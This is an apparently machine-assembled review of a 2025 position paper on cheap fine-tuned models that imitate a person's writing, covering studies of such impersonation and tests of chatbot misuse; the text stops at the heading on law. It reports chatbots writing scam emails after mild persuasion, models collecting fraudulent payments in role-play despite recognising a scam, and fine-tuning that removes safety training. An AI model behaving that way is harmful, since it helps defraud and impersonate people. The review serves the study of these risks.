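# The position paper on impersonation through cheap personalized text generation

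## What the paper argues and the technique it is about

In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025), Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, computer scientists at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), argue that anyone can now cheaply train a language model to write like a particular person. They say this makes it practical to pass off messages as that person's own for fraud, harassment or cheating, and that researchers, model developers and lawmakers have given the danger too little attention.

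Text impersonation here means imitating how a particular real person writes in order to pass off a message as theirs. Forgers did this by hand long before computers, and the paper argues that the difference now is that it is cheap.

### How a model learns to write like one person

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely each token is to come next, using its parameters (also called weights), which are billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish them, as Meta has done with its Llama models and Microsoft with Phi. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, alter it and run it on a private machine, without the developer ever seeing what it writes.

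By default, a model doesn't write in any particular person's voice. The simplest way to make it imitate someone is to prompt it with samples. The user pastes in some of the person's emails and asks for a new one in the same style. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect lasts only while the samples are in the request. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates the pasting. Software searches a store of the person's texts and adds the relevant ones to the request, so a model asked for a note to the landlord also receives earlier notes to the landlord. Prompting works with both closed and open-weight models, and it has become more useful as models have come to accept longer requests.

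Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, here one person's emails or posts, which changes the model's parameters. The resulting personalized model is more likely to use the person's greetings, clipped sentences and sign-offs by default, and it needs no samples in the request. A model learns to follow requests from pairs of requests and answers, but an email archive holds only the answers. A technique called instruction backtranslation supplies the missing requests by having a language model write, for each genuine email, a request that could have produced it.

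Adjusting every parameter takes far more memory than running the model. An eight-billion-parameter model fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and full training has to store several more numbers for each one. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of parameters and so fits on consumer hardware. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the best-known method, each original matrix of weights W stays frozen, and training learns only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

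W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the correction takes 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. RoSA, a method Alistarh helped develop, adds a second correction that changes only scattered entries of W. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, also shrinks the frozen part.

Researchers still divide the field into retrieval and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *CARD* (2026), which proposes a newer method, groups existing work this way, as do Zhang, Liu and colleagues in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. They also point to a weakness: a person's past texts mix content with style, which makes the style hard to model accurately. This should make forgery harder, because a forger wants to use the victim's style to say something the victim never said.

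### The argument in six steps

Laid out as a chain, the paper's case runs as follows.

1. Personalized models already imitate individuals well enough to deceive.
2. Making one is cheap and takes little of the person's text.
3. Such models make existing harms worse.
4. They also weaken AI-text detection and the safeguards inside models.
5. Researchers, developers and lawmakers neglect the problem.
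6. So action is due now.

Iofinova and colleagues base their case for the quality of the imitation mainly on Panza, an email-writing assistant that all three helped to build. They also print samples from two versions of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which they fine-tuned using Panza's recipe. Each version was trained on the emails of one person at Enron, the collapsed energy company whose internal mail became public. They asked each model to tell a friend called Drew about a broken phone and request money for a new one. The model of "Jeff", whose real emails are brisk, opened with "Hey Drew: Broke my phone." The model of "Kay" apologised for the bother and added that there was about enough money for a beeper. These samples cover only two writers and a couple of requests, and they don't show how often a real recipient would send money. Still, they are much more coherent than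 the output of DeepDrumpf, a Twitter bot that a researcher at MIT built in 2016 to imitate Donald Trump. DeepDrumpf produced mostly incoherent strings, and nobody could tell it what to write about.

The cost figures are the most concrete part of the paper. Fine-tuning takes a few hours on an Nvidia RTX 4080, a consumer graphics card that sold for about $1,200 in early 2025. Renting a machine in the cloud is cheaper, and with quantization the job fits on Google Colab, a cloud service with a free tier. Those numbers come from earlier work on personalization. The authors measured the speed of running a finished model themselves. A MacBook Pro that cost about $2,500 produced 16 tokens per second, or a 200-word email in around 20 seconds.

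They cite Panza's result that about 75 emails are enough to capture most of a person's writing style. They suspect that published research understates what is possible, because scientists have almost no email they may lawfully train on. Criminals can ignore that limit and use the correspondence that hackers released after breaking into Sony Pictures, or the files that the Vice Society ransomware group stole from universities and government bodies. However, the abstract refers to "small amounts of publicly available text", while the emails behind the figure of 75 were private. An attacker who has only someone's public posts must rely on the style carrying over to email, which the paper doesn't test.

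### The harms the authors expect

A phishing message tricks its recipient into handing over money, passwords or other data, and spear phishing does so with a message written for one chosen recipient. Attackers already use language models to tailor the message to its reader. Iofinova and colleagues describe an attack that also imitates a sender the target knows. The attacker picks one of the target's acquaintances, fine-tunes a model on that person's writing, and puts facts about the target into the prompt. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) already warned of scammers who would ask for money or personal details while impersonating a colleague or relative of the victim. The 2025 paper adds the claim that such impersonation has become cheap enough for an ordinary person to carry out.

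That matters most for revenge and bullying, where the attacker knows the person imitated and wants to hurt them. The paper's examples are a rude resignation letter to the victim's boss and a message to a friend confessing to stealing cash from her wallet. Such an attacker may have little technical skill and no powerful computer, but does have the victim's old messages and can use free tools to imitate their style. To be convincing, the message must also come from a believable account, which an acquaintance may be able to arrange by picking up the victim's phone or laptop.

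Students who cheat would use the model to imitate their own writing. The authors cite a British survey in which 13% of students had a model generate text for their assignments and then edited it, while a further 5% pasted the output in unchanged. They suggest that fear of detection holds many others back. A model that writes like the student would remove that risk and the need to edit, so the student wouldn't even have to read the essay. The same model could hide plagiarism by rewriting another scholar's work in the student's style. This is a prediction about incentives, and the paper also cites a study of high-school students that found cheating about as common after ChatGPT's release as before.

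The last harm on the list combines personalized text with voice cloning. Voice cloning is already easy, and a personalized model could write the script, so a faked call would have the person's turns of phrase as well as their voice. The authors say that more research is needed here.

In the phishing case, the paper counts a second victim, the person whose style the forger borrowed. It argues that people may legitimately object to such imitation whether or not the recipient loses money, and that they currently have few ways to seek redress. This is a fair point, but it applies to more than personalized models. A crude forgery in someone's name also wrongs that person, although a good imitation is harder to disown.

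The later steps of the argument depend on personalization making these harms worse than generic AI text already does, and the paper has the least direct evidence for this claim. It responds to this objection by saying that further research should quantify the effect, that the threat is credible enough to act on meanwhile, that the imitated person suffers in any case, and that several of the proposed remedies would also work against ordinary AI-written fraud. These are reasons to act under uncertainty, but they do not show that a message in a friend's style deceives more people than a competent message that imitates no one.

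### Why text differs from other deepfakes

A deepfake is AI-generated media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Images, audio and video have caused most of the alarm, but Iofinova and colleagues give three reasons for treating text as a separate problem.

One reason the paper sets text apart is that people can fine-tune and run text models on their own machines, where nobody can audit the use. The difference is smaller than suggested, since the paper also mentions a speech model designed for consumer hardware.

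The other two reasons are stronger. The first is that harmful requests look like ordinary ones. People do quit their jobs in anger, confess to friends and ask for loans, and the request "write to Drew and ask for money" doesn't show whether the person typing it is the one who will sign the message. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for bomb instructions, but the wording of these requests provides little basis for refusing. The second reason is that short texts are hard to watermark. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can later recognise, and it takes a fair number of words for the pattern to stand out from chance. An email or a tweet may be too short, whereas even a small image contains many thousands of pixels.

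The paper argues that personalization also makes AI-generated text harder to detect. Detectors that judge whether a person or a model wrote a text are already fragile, because a second model can paraphrase the output to evade them. One proposed defence is for developers to store everything their models write and compare suspect texts against those records. But a model fine-tuned on one person's writing is designed to produce text that differs statistically from the output of the original model and of models fine-tuned on other people, and nobody has a record of its output to compare with. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusals, even when the user doesn't intend it. The paper's concern here is the novice with a grudge, who might disable safeguards without knowing they existed.

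The position paper argues that impersonation through personalized text generation has been neglected. Its evidence is a small test in which most chatbots complied with harmful requests, legal definitions of "deepfake" that leave out text, and research on personalization that seldom mentions impersonation.

The authors also answer people who accept the risk but see no need for special action. Some say that every advance brings new risks and that defences follow in time. The authors reply that this leaves safety to chance, and that nobody can now recall the open-weight models already in circulation. Some researchers hold that misuse is for others to deal with. The authors have some sympathy with this, but note that much of the field now works for companies, and that those who build a technique can see its dangers early. They call cryptographic signatures, which prove that a message came from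 a given account or device, helpful and probably necessary. But adoption has been slow, and a signature doesn't protect against an acquaintance who has the victim's laptop.

### Publication history and the authors' own stake

The paper by Iofinova and colleagues is a preprint and was not published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They posted the first version online on 10 February 2025 and a revision on 2 June. The first version follows ICML's format and is marked "Preprint. Under Review." ICML invites position papers, which are written to argue for a view about what should be done, alongside ordinary research papers; the 2025 deadline was 30 January. The paper does not appear among the position papers in the official proceedings, PMLR's *International Conference on Machine Learning* (2025), or in the list kept by the computer-science bibliography dblp, *42nd ICML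 2025* (2025). In May 2026 ISTA's repository still listed it as a draft preprint and as part of Iofinova's doctoral dissertation.

The February version of the abstract gave one example of misuse, phishing emails. The June version adds fraudulent social media accounts and people who use models of themselves to escape AI-text detection. It also drops the phrase "at scale", which the February version applied to impersonation by malicious actors.

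The position paper supports further development of the technology and asks that safeguards accompany it. One of its authors, Iofinova, also works on the technology. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that writes emails in the user's own style without requiring them to upload a private archive to a company. Iofinova's dissertation, *On the utility and effects of efficiency in artificial neural networks* (2026), reports that personalization by fine-tuning is highly feasible with very little data and computing power. XISTA, the institute's innovation network, has since given Iofinova a fellowship to explore possible products and ventures based on private AI that writes in the user's own voice.

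The authors know from experience how little the technique requires, and they have no obvious interest in frightening people away from it. They do have an interest in showing that the imitation is good, and much of the evidence for that comes from their own system, Panza. Panza's model runs entirely on the user's laptop, which is attractive because it keeps the user's email private, but this worries the authors because it would also hide a forger's work.

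## Experiments on whether a model can pass for a particular person

Nicolicioiu and colleagues posted a preprint on Panza, the email assistant that is the source of much of the position paper's evidence, in 2024 and published the paper in March 2026. Other groups have since run larger tests, and some found much less alarming results.

### How Panza works and how to score an imitation

Panza trains on a person's real emails, each paired with an instruction written by a language model, such as a request to write to Joanne and set up a meeting on Wednesday. The instruction already contains most of the facts, so Panza mainly learns how that person would phrase them.

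Panza can also use RAG to add similar old emails to each request. This helped an untuned model but made a fine-tuned model less accurate on average, apparently because the fine-tuned model reused too much of the old emails. Nicolicioiu and colleagues avoided this by also including retrieved emails during training, so that the model could learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

They scored the results mainly with two measures. BLEU compares each generated email with the one the person really sent, by counting the runs of one to four words that the two share:

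BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the generated email that also occur in the real one, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. B is a penalty for output that is too short. MAUVE compares a whole set of generated emails with a set of real ones and gives a score near 1 when the two sets are statistically alike. As a rough guide, people found the emails plausible when a model scored above 0.2 on BLEU and 0.75 on MAUVE.

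In one test of Panza, Nicolicioiu and colleagues had each person's model write emails from everybody else's instructions. MAUVE was between 0.6 and 1.0 when the model and the real emails belonged to the same person, and close to 0 otherwise. BLEU hardly changed. So MAUVE is sensitive to whose style an email is in, while BLEU mostly reflects whether the email conveys the intended content.

That affects how to read the result on data size, which the position paper relies on. The team trained models for seven people on 25 to 150 emails each and compared them with models trained on all the available emails. With 25 emails, BLEU was already about 90% of its maximum, and with 75 to 100 it matched full training. MAUVE was about 85% of its maximum with 25 emails and took longer to level off. BLEU therefore levels off earlier, but it measures little about style. Full training also used little data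 for three of the seven people, only about 120 to 170 emails each. In the published abstract, Nicolicioiu and colleagues still conclude that fewer than 100 emails are enough for a convincing imitation, but that conclusion needs evidence from human readers.

### Whether acquaintances can tell

Panza's impersonation study used such readers. People who knew an author and the author's writing saw 20 emails: five genuine, five from a model trained on 80% of the author's emails, five from a model trained on 75 emails, and five from the untuned Llama model. They knew that a computer had written some of the emails, and they marked each one as credible or suspicious. The table gives the combined results, with 95% Wilson confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

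| Source of the email | Marked suspicious | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The real author | 6 of 25 | 12% to 43% |
| Panza, full training set | 7 of 25 | 14% to 48% |
| Panza, 75 emails | 8 of 25 | 17% to 52% |
| Untuned Llama | 16 of 25 | 45% to 80% |

The fine-tuned models clearly did better than the untuned one, but it is much harder to say whether they did as well as the real author. For the 75-email model, 25 judgments are too few to tell whether the true rate is 17%, which would mean that its forgeries aroused hardly any suspicion, or 52%, which would mean that readers doubted about half of them.

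Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they're based on the assumption that the judgments are independent. One evaluator marked all five emails from the full model as suspicious, while the evaluators for the other four subjects marked only two of 20 emails that way. It's also unclear how many people took part. In the February 2025 version of the preprint, Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe three pairs of volunteers, including two pairs made up of the same two people with the roles swapped, but their results table lists five subjects.

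The study is also limited in what it can show about fraud. Panza generated its test emails from instructions based on messages the author had really sent, so the content was always something the author would say, while a forger usually wants to send something the author wouldn't say.

In a separate test, people who knew two authors who were friends tried to match emails to the models that wrote them. They chose from four models, including one for each author. For emails from the two authors' models, they chose correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and most of their mistakes confused one author with the other. The models had evidently picked up something personal, though the two friends in each pair may also have written alike.

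A chat is a harder test than an email because the reader can ask questions. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 participants hold three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The team fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the message history of each of the 12 people being imitated. Some of these histories went back as far as 11 years. Most of the models also had a "memory", a set of summaries of past conversations that the software could search for personal facts. To hide the machine's speed, the team delayed its replies to match the person's typing. After each chat, the participant judged whether the partner was human.

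| Chat partner | Chats | Judged human (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Llama, full history, with memory | 108 | 44.4% ± 4.8 |
| Llama, full history, no memory | 93 | 42.1% ± 4.6 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35.1% ± 4.5 |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25.4% ± 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25.0% ± 4.0 |
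| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 12.5% ± 3.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5.4% ± 2.2 |

Participants took their real acquaintance for a human in only 71% of chats, so the best imitation's 44% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. The gap is large, but the result is still striking for a small model tested on people who were looking for a fake. Most participants were computer-science students in their early twenties with some experience of AI. Shi and colleagues suspect that the general public would be worse at spotting the imitation, but they didn't test this.

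Their claim about small amounts of data is weaker. They stress that a model tuned on only 500 examples could beat the best prompted model. The margin was 0.4 percentage points, and each figure had a standard error of four points or more, so there was no real gain over prompting. The prompted Claude's only samples of the person's style were the 15 to 38 messages in a chat excerpt. More training text did help, roughly as one would expect from Panza's slower MAUVE curve.

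Participants in the conversations did well at spotting an imitation when they asked about current events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the other person was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. Even friends and siblings had trouble if they rarely texted the person being imitated. Someone who acts on a forged email without replying never gets to ask such questions, which is one reason Panza's emails may have fared better than the chatbots. All the models eventually went along with fraud scenarios, such as inventing an emergency to ask for money.

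### Fine-tuning against prompting

The fine-tuned models beat the prompted ones in both of these studies. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared fine-tuning and prompting on literary writing, with many more judgments. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini received the same brief, including 20 sample excerpts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors. The fine-tuning method was much like Panza's, using model-written descriptions of the excerpts as the instructions.

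Readers saw a human imitation and an AI imitation next to a genuine passage and picked the one closer to the author's style. When the AI was only prompted, expert readers strongly preferred the human version (odds ratio 0.16, where 1 means no preference). After fine-tuning, they chose the AI version about 74% of the time (odds ratio 8.16). College-educated general readers had no preference between the human and prompted versions, but chose the fine-tuned version about 80% of the time. Across all readers, the fine-tuned version was chosen over the expert writers' version more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors. The median cost was $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words.

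This is strong evidence that fine-tuning captures style that readers notice. It's weaker evidence about deception, because each comparison was between two imitations. A reader who finds the AI's version closer to Margaret Atwood than a student's version may still be quite sure that Atwood didn't write it. GPT-4o's original training data also probably included work by many of these authors, but it wouldn't include the writing of a private person such as a landlord.

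Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of training text and the quality of the imitation. This means that a writer's tenth novel adds little to the first several, but it doesn't show that a few dozen emails are enough, because their models were trained on far more text than that. At the price they give, $25 per million tokens, even the cheapest model's training processed nearly 900,000 tokens. Panza's average generated email has about 100 tokens, so 75 emails of that length come to 7,500.

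### When software is the judge

Three studies tested prompting alone and used software instead of human readers. Their results are mostly bad news for the forger.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, had six models imitate 400 everyday writers. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person. Authorship verification software then judged whether the model's version of that text and the original had the same author. It accepted about 96% of emails, a similar share of news articles, 50% to 66% of Reddit posts, depending on the model, and only about 17% to 21% of blogs. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made very little difference.

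The figure for emails is less alarming when compared with the baseline. When four of the models had only the summary and no samples, the software still accepted about 85% of their emails. These models had no style to imitate, so much of the match must have come from shared content or from how similar office emails are in general.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, set a task closer to the forger's. They gave GPT-4o a text by one person and had it rewrite the text in the style of somebody else, so the content never came from the person imitated. They did this for emails, text messages and tweets and ran the results through six verification methods. Three of the methods replaced topic words with neutral markers so that only grammar and phrasing counted. Each method's output was a log-likelihood ratio:

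LLR = log [ P(evidence if same author) / P(evidence if different authors) ]

A positive value supports the claim that the imitated person wrote the text, a negative value is evidence against it, and a value near zero is inconclusive. The great majority of values were negative. The evidence against the claim was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails, and one of the six methods often gave inconclusive results. Elaborate prompts, including one that had the model draft several plans and vote on them, worked no better than a single sentence of instructions.

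Both studies used the Enron emails, so genre can't explain why Wang and colleagues' verifier accepted nearly all the imitations while Zeng and Nini's methods rejected most. The more likely reason is that Wang and colleagues took the content from the imitated person and Zeng and Nini did not. Zeng and Nini also point out that they used established forensic methods, while the earlier team trained its own verifier.

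Newer models have changed this less than one might expect. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their very consistent styles. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its style and measured the distance between an imitation and the real reviews. An imitation succeeded if the distance was below 0.265, the value that best separates pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time. None of the other five models succeeded more than 2.5% of the time, and their imitations were on average further from the target's reviews than one reviewer's texts typically are from another's.

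Gemini's lead came mostly from copying. Under each of two prompts, one of which explicitly told it not to copy, it produced around 700 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the sample reviews. A comparison of the reviewers' own texts with one another found 58 such matches. Reused sentences might still fool someone who doesn't remember the originals, but they help only when the forger wants to say what the victim has already said.

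These results apply to simple attacks. Gupta and Ishihara cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose more strategic attacks with open models got impersonations past verification software in up to 78% of attempts. All three teams also left out fine-tuning because they considered it impractical or more than a casual wrongdoer would bother with, whereas the position paper argues that it has become easy.

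### How the results fit together

These results are compatible because the imitations that fooled 44% of friends came from fine-tuned models, while the software that nearly always rejected imitations was mostly examining prompted models. IMPersona's prompted models also did poorly with human judges.

The judges also differ in what they can detect. Zeng and Nini found that the imitations used a more varied vocabulary than the people they imitated. Real people repeat themselves, and a program that counts word patterns can detect when the repetition is missing, but a busy recipient probably won't. Zeng and Nini also recall a murder case in which a man posed as his dead wife in emails to her family and friends for almost three years, copying her fondness for semicolons. Forensic linguists later noticed that he used the semicolon in a different grammatical role from hers, but by then the emails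 had already deceived people.

The results for human readers matter more for fraud, since the victim decides before any analyst sees the message, while the software results matter more for clearing someone's name afterwards. The software results are fairly reassuring about prompting, but none of these studies fine-tuned a model on an ordinary person's emails or messages and then put the output through forensic verification. Such a test would have to compare genres, because office emails seem to be the easiest to imitate and blogs and tweets among the hardest.

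### What imitation does to AI-text detectors

Unlike authorship verification, AI-text detectors don't need known samples of the supposed writer, but imitation causes them more trouble. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces StyloBench, a test set built from books by seven well-known authors, posts by many bloggers, and machine imitations of both. Detectors that worked well on general text became unstable on the imitations. On the literary ones, several tended to rate the machine's text as more human than the author's.

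Gao and colleagues' explanation is that many detectors assume human writing is more varied than machine writing, which often stops being true when a model imitates an individual. Zeng and Nini observed something similar. The excess variety that helps a verifier reject an imitation can lead a detector to accept it as human.

How hard an imitation is to detect depends on the detector and on how the imitation was made. The main tests covered detectors that rely on a few fixed statistical features. Detectors trained on imitations can become accurate on similar ones, but they work poorly on new kinds of text. Prompted imitations are still fairly easy to catch. A commercial detector flagged most of those made by Wang and colleagues, and in the study of novelists, detectors caught nearly all the prompted passages but almost none of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuning result supports the position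 paper's claim that personalization weakens detection, at least for models fine-tuned on a large body of work.

### Private text and public text

Like Panza, IMPersona used private text, so neither directly tests the position paper's claim about small amounts of public text. Shi and colleagues used years of private messages, with the consent of both parties. They mention the abundance of personal text on social media as a reason for concern, but they did not train any models on it.

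The experiments therefore represent impersonation by an acquaintance, who already has the victim's messages, better than impersonation by a stranger. A stranger may have only blog or forum posts, which were among the genres that prompted models imitated worst. Wang and colleagues couldn't test whether a style learned from posts carries over to email, because they had no collection of writing by the same people in several genres.

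## Evidence from deployed chatbots, reported incidents and legal texts

An impersonator can ask a chatbot to write a forged letter instead of training a model to do it. The position paper includes a small test of whether chatbots would comply.

### Whether chatbots will write the letter

Iofinova and colleagues asked each of five models for four messages: an angry email quitting a job, a confession of petty theft to a friend, a note asking parents to promote an online art shop, and a plea for a $200 loan through an unfamiliar payment site. They scored 16 of the 20 attempts as outright successes. Gemini, Llama and Phi wrote all four messages. ChatGPT wrote the resignation only after a second message confirmed that it should be angry. Claude refused to write the resignation and the confession. It identified the loan request as phishing and wrote a version that replaced the suspicious site with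 ordinary bank transfers.

The printed answers suggest a slightly lower count. The team scored Claude's note to the parents as a full success, but the note leaves the shop's address out of its body and ends with a statement that Claude couldn't verify the site. The address is the only dangerous part of that request, so this result looks much like the altered loan letter. It's also unclear which OpenAI and Anthropic models the team tested. The paper's main text lists ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the appendix lists GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other three models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3.5 Mini.

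The team reported all four prompts they tried and didn't rework the wording, which rules out cherry-picking. But they tried each request only once and gave the models no samples of anyone's writing. The letters are in the chatbots' usual voice, mostly with a placeholder for the name. So the test measured whether a chatbot would write something harmful if sent in another person's name, not whether it would help imitate that person. Claude refused two requests, objecting to rudeness in one and to confessing a crime in the other, and neither objection was about impersonation. People often have legitimate reasons to request a resignation letter, so a chatbot that refuses to write one isn't obviously safer.

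All of these models are now well out of date. In 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, tested six chatbots with requests that made the criminal purpose much plainer. According to the report in Carrier Management (2025), a trade magazine for insurers, most of the chatbots refused when asked openly for emails to defraud elderly people, but complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story. The answers also varied between sessions. Grok declined to write an email asking pensioners for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later. This variation is a good reason to distrust any test that tries each request only once.

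Reuters and Heiding then sent nine of the emails to 108 elderly volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked on a link. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) puts the total number of emails sent at 268, of which 12, or about 4.5%, worked. This per-email rate is the better figure to compare with the 5.8% success rate that Proofpoint, a security company, found for simulated phishing emails that its clients sent to their own staff. The reporters had picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, and the ones they describe came from invented charities and discount schemes, not from anyone the recipient knew.

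The UK government's AI Security Institute got a more reassuring result. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. On a six-point scale of how usable the responses were, 88.5% scored one or two, meaning a refusal or generic information. Only 5.6% contained material that was ready to use. Much of the difference from Reuters probably comes from what the two teams asked for. Mai and colleagues asked about the whole crime, from planning to avoiding detection, while Reuters mostly asked for a persuasive email, which chatbots are good at writing.

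Two of the 14 were open-weight models fine-tuned to remove their safety training, and 22.5% of their responses were ready to use. This figure matters more for the position paper because the forger it describes also uses an open-weight model and can remove its safeguards.

The newest test suggests that models still cooperate when a harmful request looks ordinary. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, told ten current models to play a seller who gives away patio furniture and gets the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. This is a common scam, though the word "scam" wasn't in the instructions. The same model played the buyer, and 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%) ended in payment. Of the four buyer characters, only the most guarded, who wanted signs that the seller was a person who could be found, usually refused to pay. Some models persuaded even this buyer by making up a name and phone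 number. No real person was imitated, and because a model played the buyer, the 61% can't be read as the share of human buyers who would pay.

In Squire's test, Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 took the money in 25, and in 88 it stayed in the role but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the money in 78, and in 65 of those its reasoning had identified a possible scam. A company's record on one test does not reliably predict its record on another, since Grok had written scam emails for Reuters and Claude had been the most cautious model in the 2024 test. The tests are too different to show whether safeguards have improved overall. None of them asked a chatbot to copy a particular person's style, though the imitating models in *IMPersona* eventually went along with every deceptive scenario.

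### The Rubio case and other incidents

In mid-June 2025, somebody posing as Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The impostor used it to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Hudson and Natanson broke the story in the Washington Post article *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. Citing a senior official and a State Department cable dated 3 July, they reported that the messages used AI to mimic Rubio's voice and writing style.

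The published extracts from the cable don't mention writing style. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes it at length, and the relevant phrase is "AI-generated text and voice messages". The cable describes voicemails to at least two people and one text message inviting the recipient to talk on Signal. Such an invitation gives little opportunity to imitate someone's writing style. Officials declined to discuss what the messages contained.

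The claim about style therefore rests on the Post's summary of an unnamed official and of a cable whose published extracts don't include it. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later quoted a similar claim in a letter, but they took it from news coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation.

It is also unknown whether the impostor trained a model on Rubio's texts or put samples of them in a prompt, since none of the reports mentions either. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told the Post that cloning the voice would take 15 to 20 seconds of audio, after which the impostor types what Rubio should say. So a person could have written every word. Farid added that voicemails work well because they aren't interactive, which fits the finding in *IMPersona* that people often exposed an imitation by asking it questions.

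The Post couldn't establish whether any official replied. One US official told the Associated Press that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

Similar cases from that year also give little sign of imitated writing. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in texts and calls. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in Wiles's personal phone, and some people heard a voice like hers. The FBI warned that spring of a campaign against officials and their contacts that used text messages and AI-generated voice messages, but it did not say whether a person or AI wrote the texts. The State Department cable also described a separate campaign, linked to Russia, against the Gmail accounts of scholars, activists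 and journalists. The sender posed as a State Department official who didn't exist, so there was no style to copy.

Accounts of ordinary fraud mention AI-written text much more often. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said people were using Claude to make fraudulent messages more believable. Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI data, but that total includes fraud committed without AI.

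None of these accounts describes a fraudster copying how a particular person writes. Such copying may be rare, but it would also be hard to notice. A victim fooled by a good imitation will probably report a message from a friend's account and have no reason to mention the writing style. A forged confession between teenagers may never be reported to the FBI.

### Whether imitating the sender makes fraud worse

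The lack of documented cases gives some weight to the objection that personalization adds nothing to the harm. Generic AI text is already effective. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) describes a Brigham Young University study in which messages written with GPT-4 fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. Gaetano's *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (2026) describes a study of romance scams in which bots persuaded 46% of people to install a suspicious app and human scammers persuaded 18%. A romance scam usually starts with a stranger whose writing the victim has never seen.

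A trial could settle whether imitating a person's writing style makes recipients more likely to comply with a request. It would send the same request from the same apparent sender in two versions, one in that person's style and one in generic prose, and compare how many recipients comply with each. No such trial seems to have been published.

The closest study is also from Brigham Young. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each of 180 working adults, using four levels of detail that ranged from the name of the workplace to a colleague's name and a shared project. From the lowest level to the highest, average convincingness rose from 56.6 to 64.3 out of 100, and the share of responses in which participants chose to open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so the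 link figures reflect stated intentions rather than real clicks.

This trial varied what the writer knew about the recipient, and no email posed as an actual colleague. The participants' explanations are more relevant to impersonation. Tone and style came up in 46% of them, as often as personal details did. One participant trusted a message because it was casual, "which is typical of our office". Another saw stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" as signs of a scam. A model trained on a colleague's emails should match that colleague's tone and style more often than a generic model.

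The same explanations show how a forger with the right style could still fail. Wrong details gave some emails away, including one that told a participant who doesn't use lesson plans to bring them. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because a real colleague would have called or used a chat program instead.

Panza's impersonation study also bears on the objection. Its readers doubted emails from the untuned model twice as often as emails from the model trained on 75 emails, and the two sets differed mainly in how they were written. But these readers were looking for fakes, and nobody asked them for money.

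Together, this evidence makes it plausible that imitation helps when the recipient knows how the sender writes. It probably matters little in mass phishing and most in the revenge cases, where a close friend reads the forged confession and would find generic prose odd.

The authors' point about the second victim holds regardless of how the trial would turn out. Their other reply, that the threat is credible enough to act on, is weaker. It can justify precautions that impose little burden, but a burdensome measure aimed only at personalized models needs some estimate of how much harm those models add.

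### What the law covers

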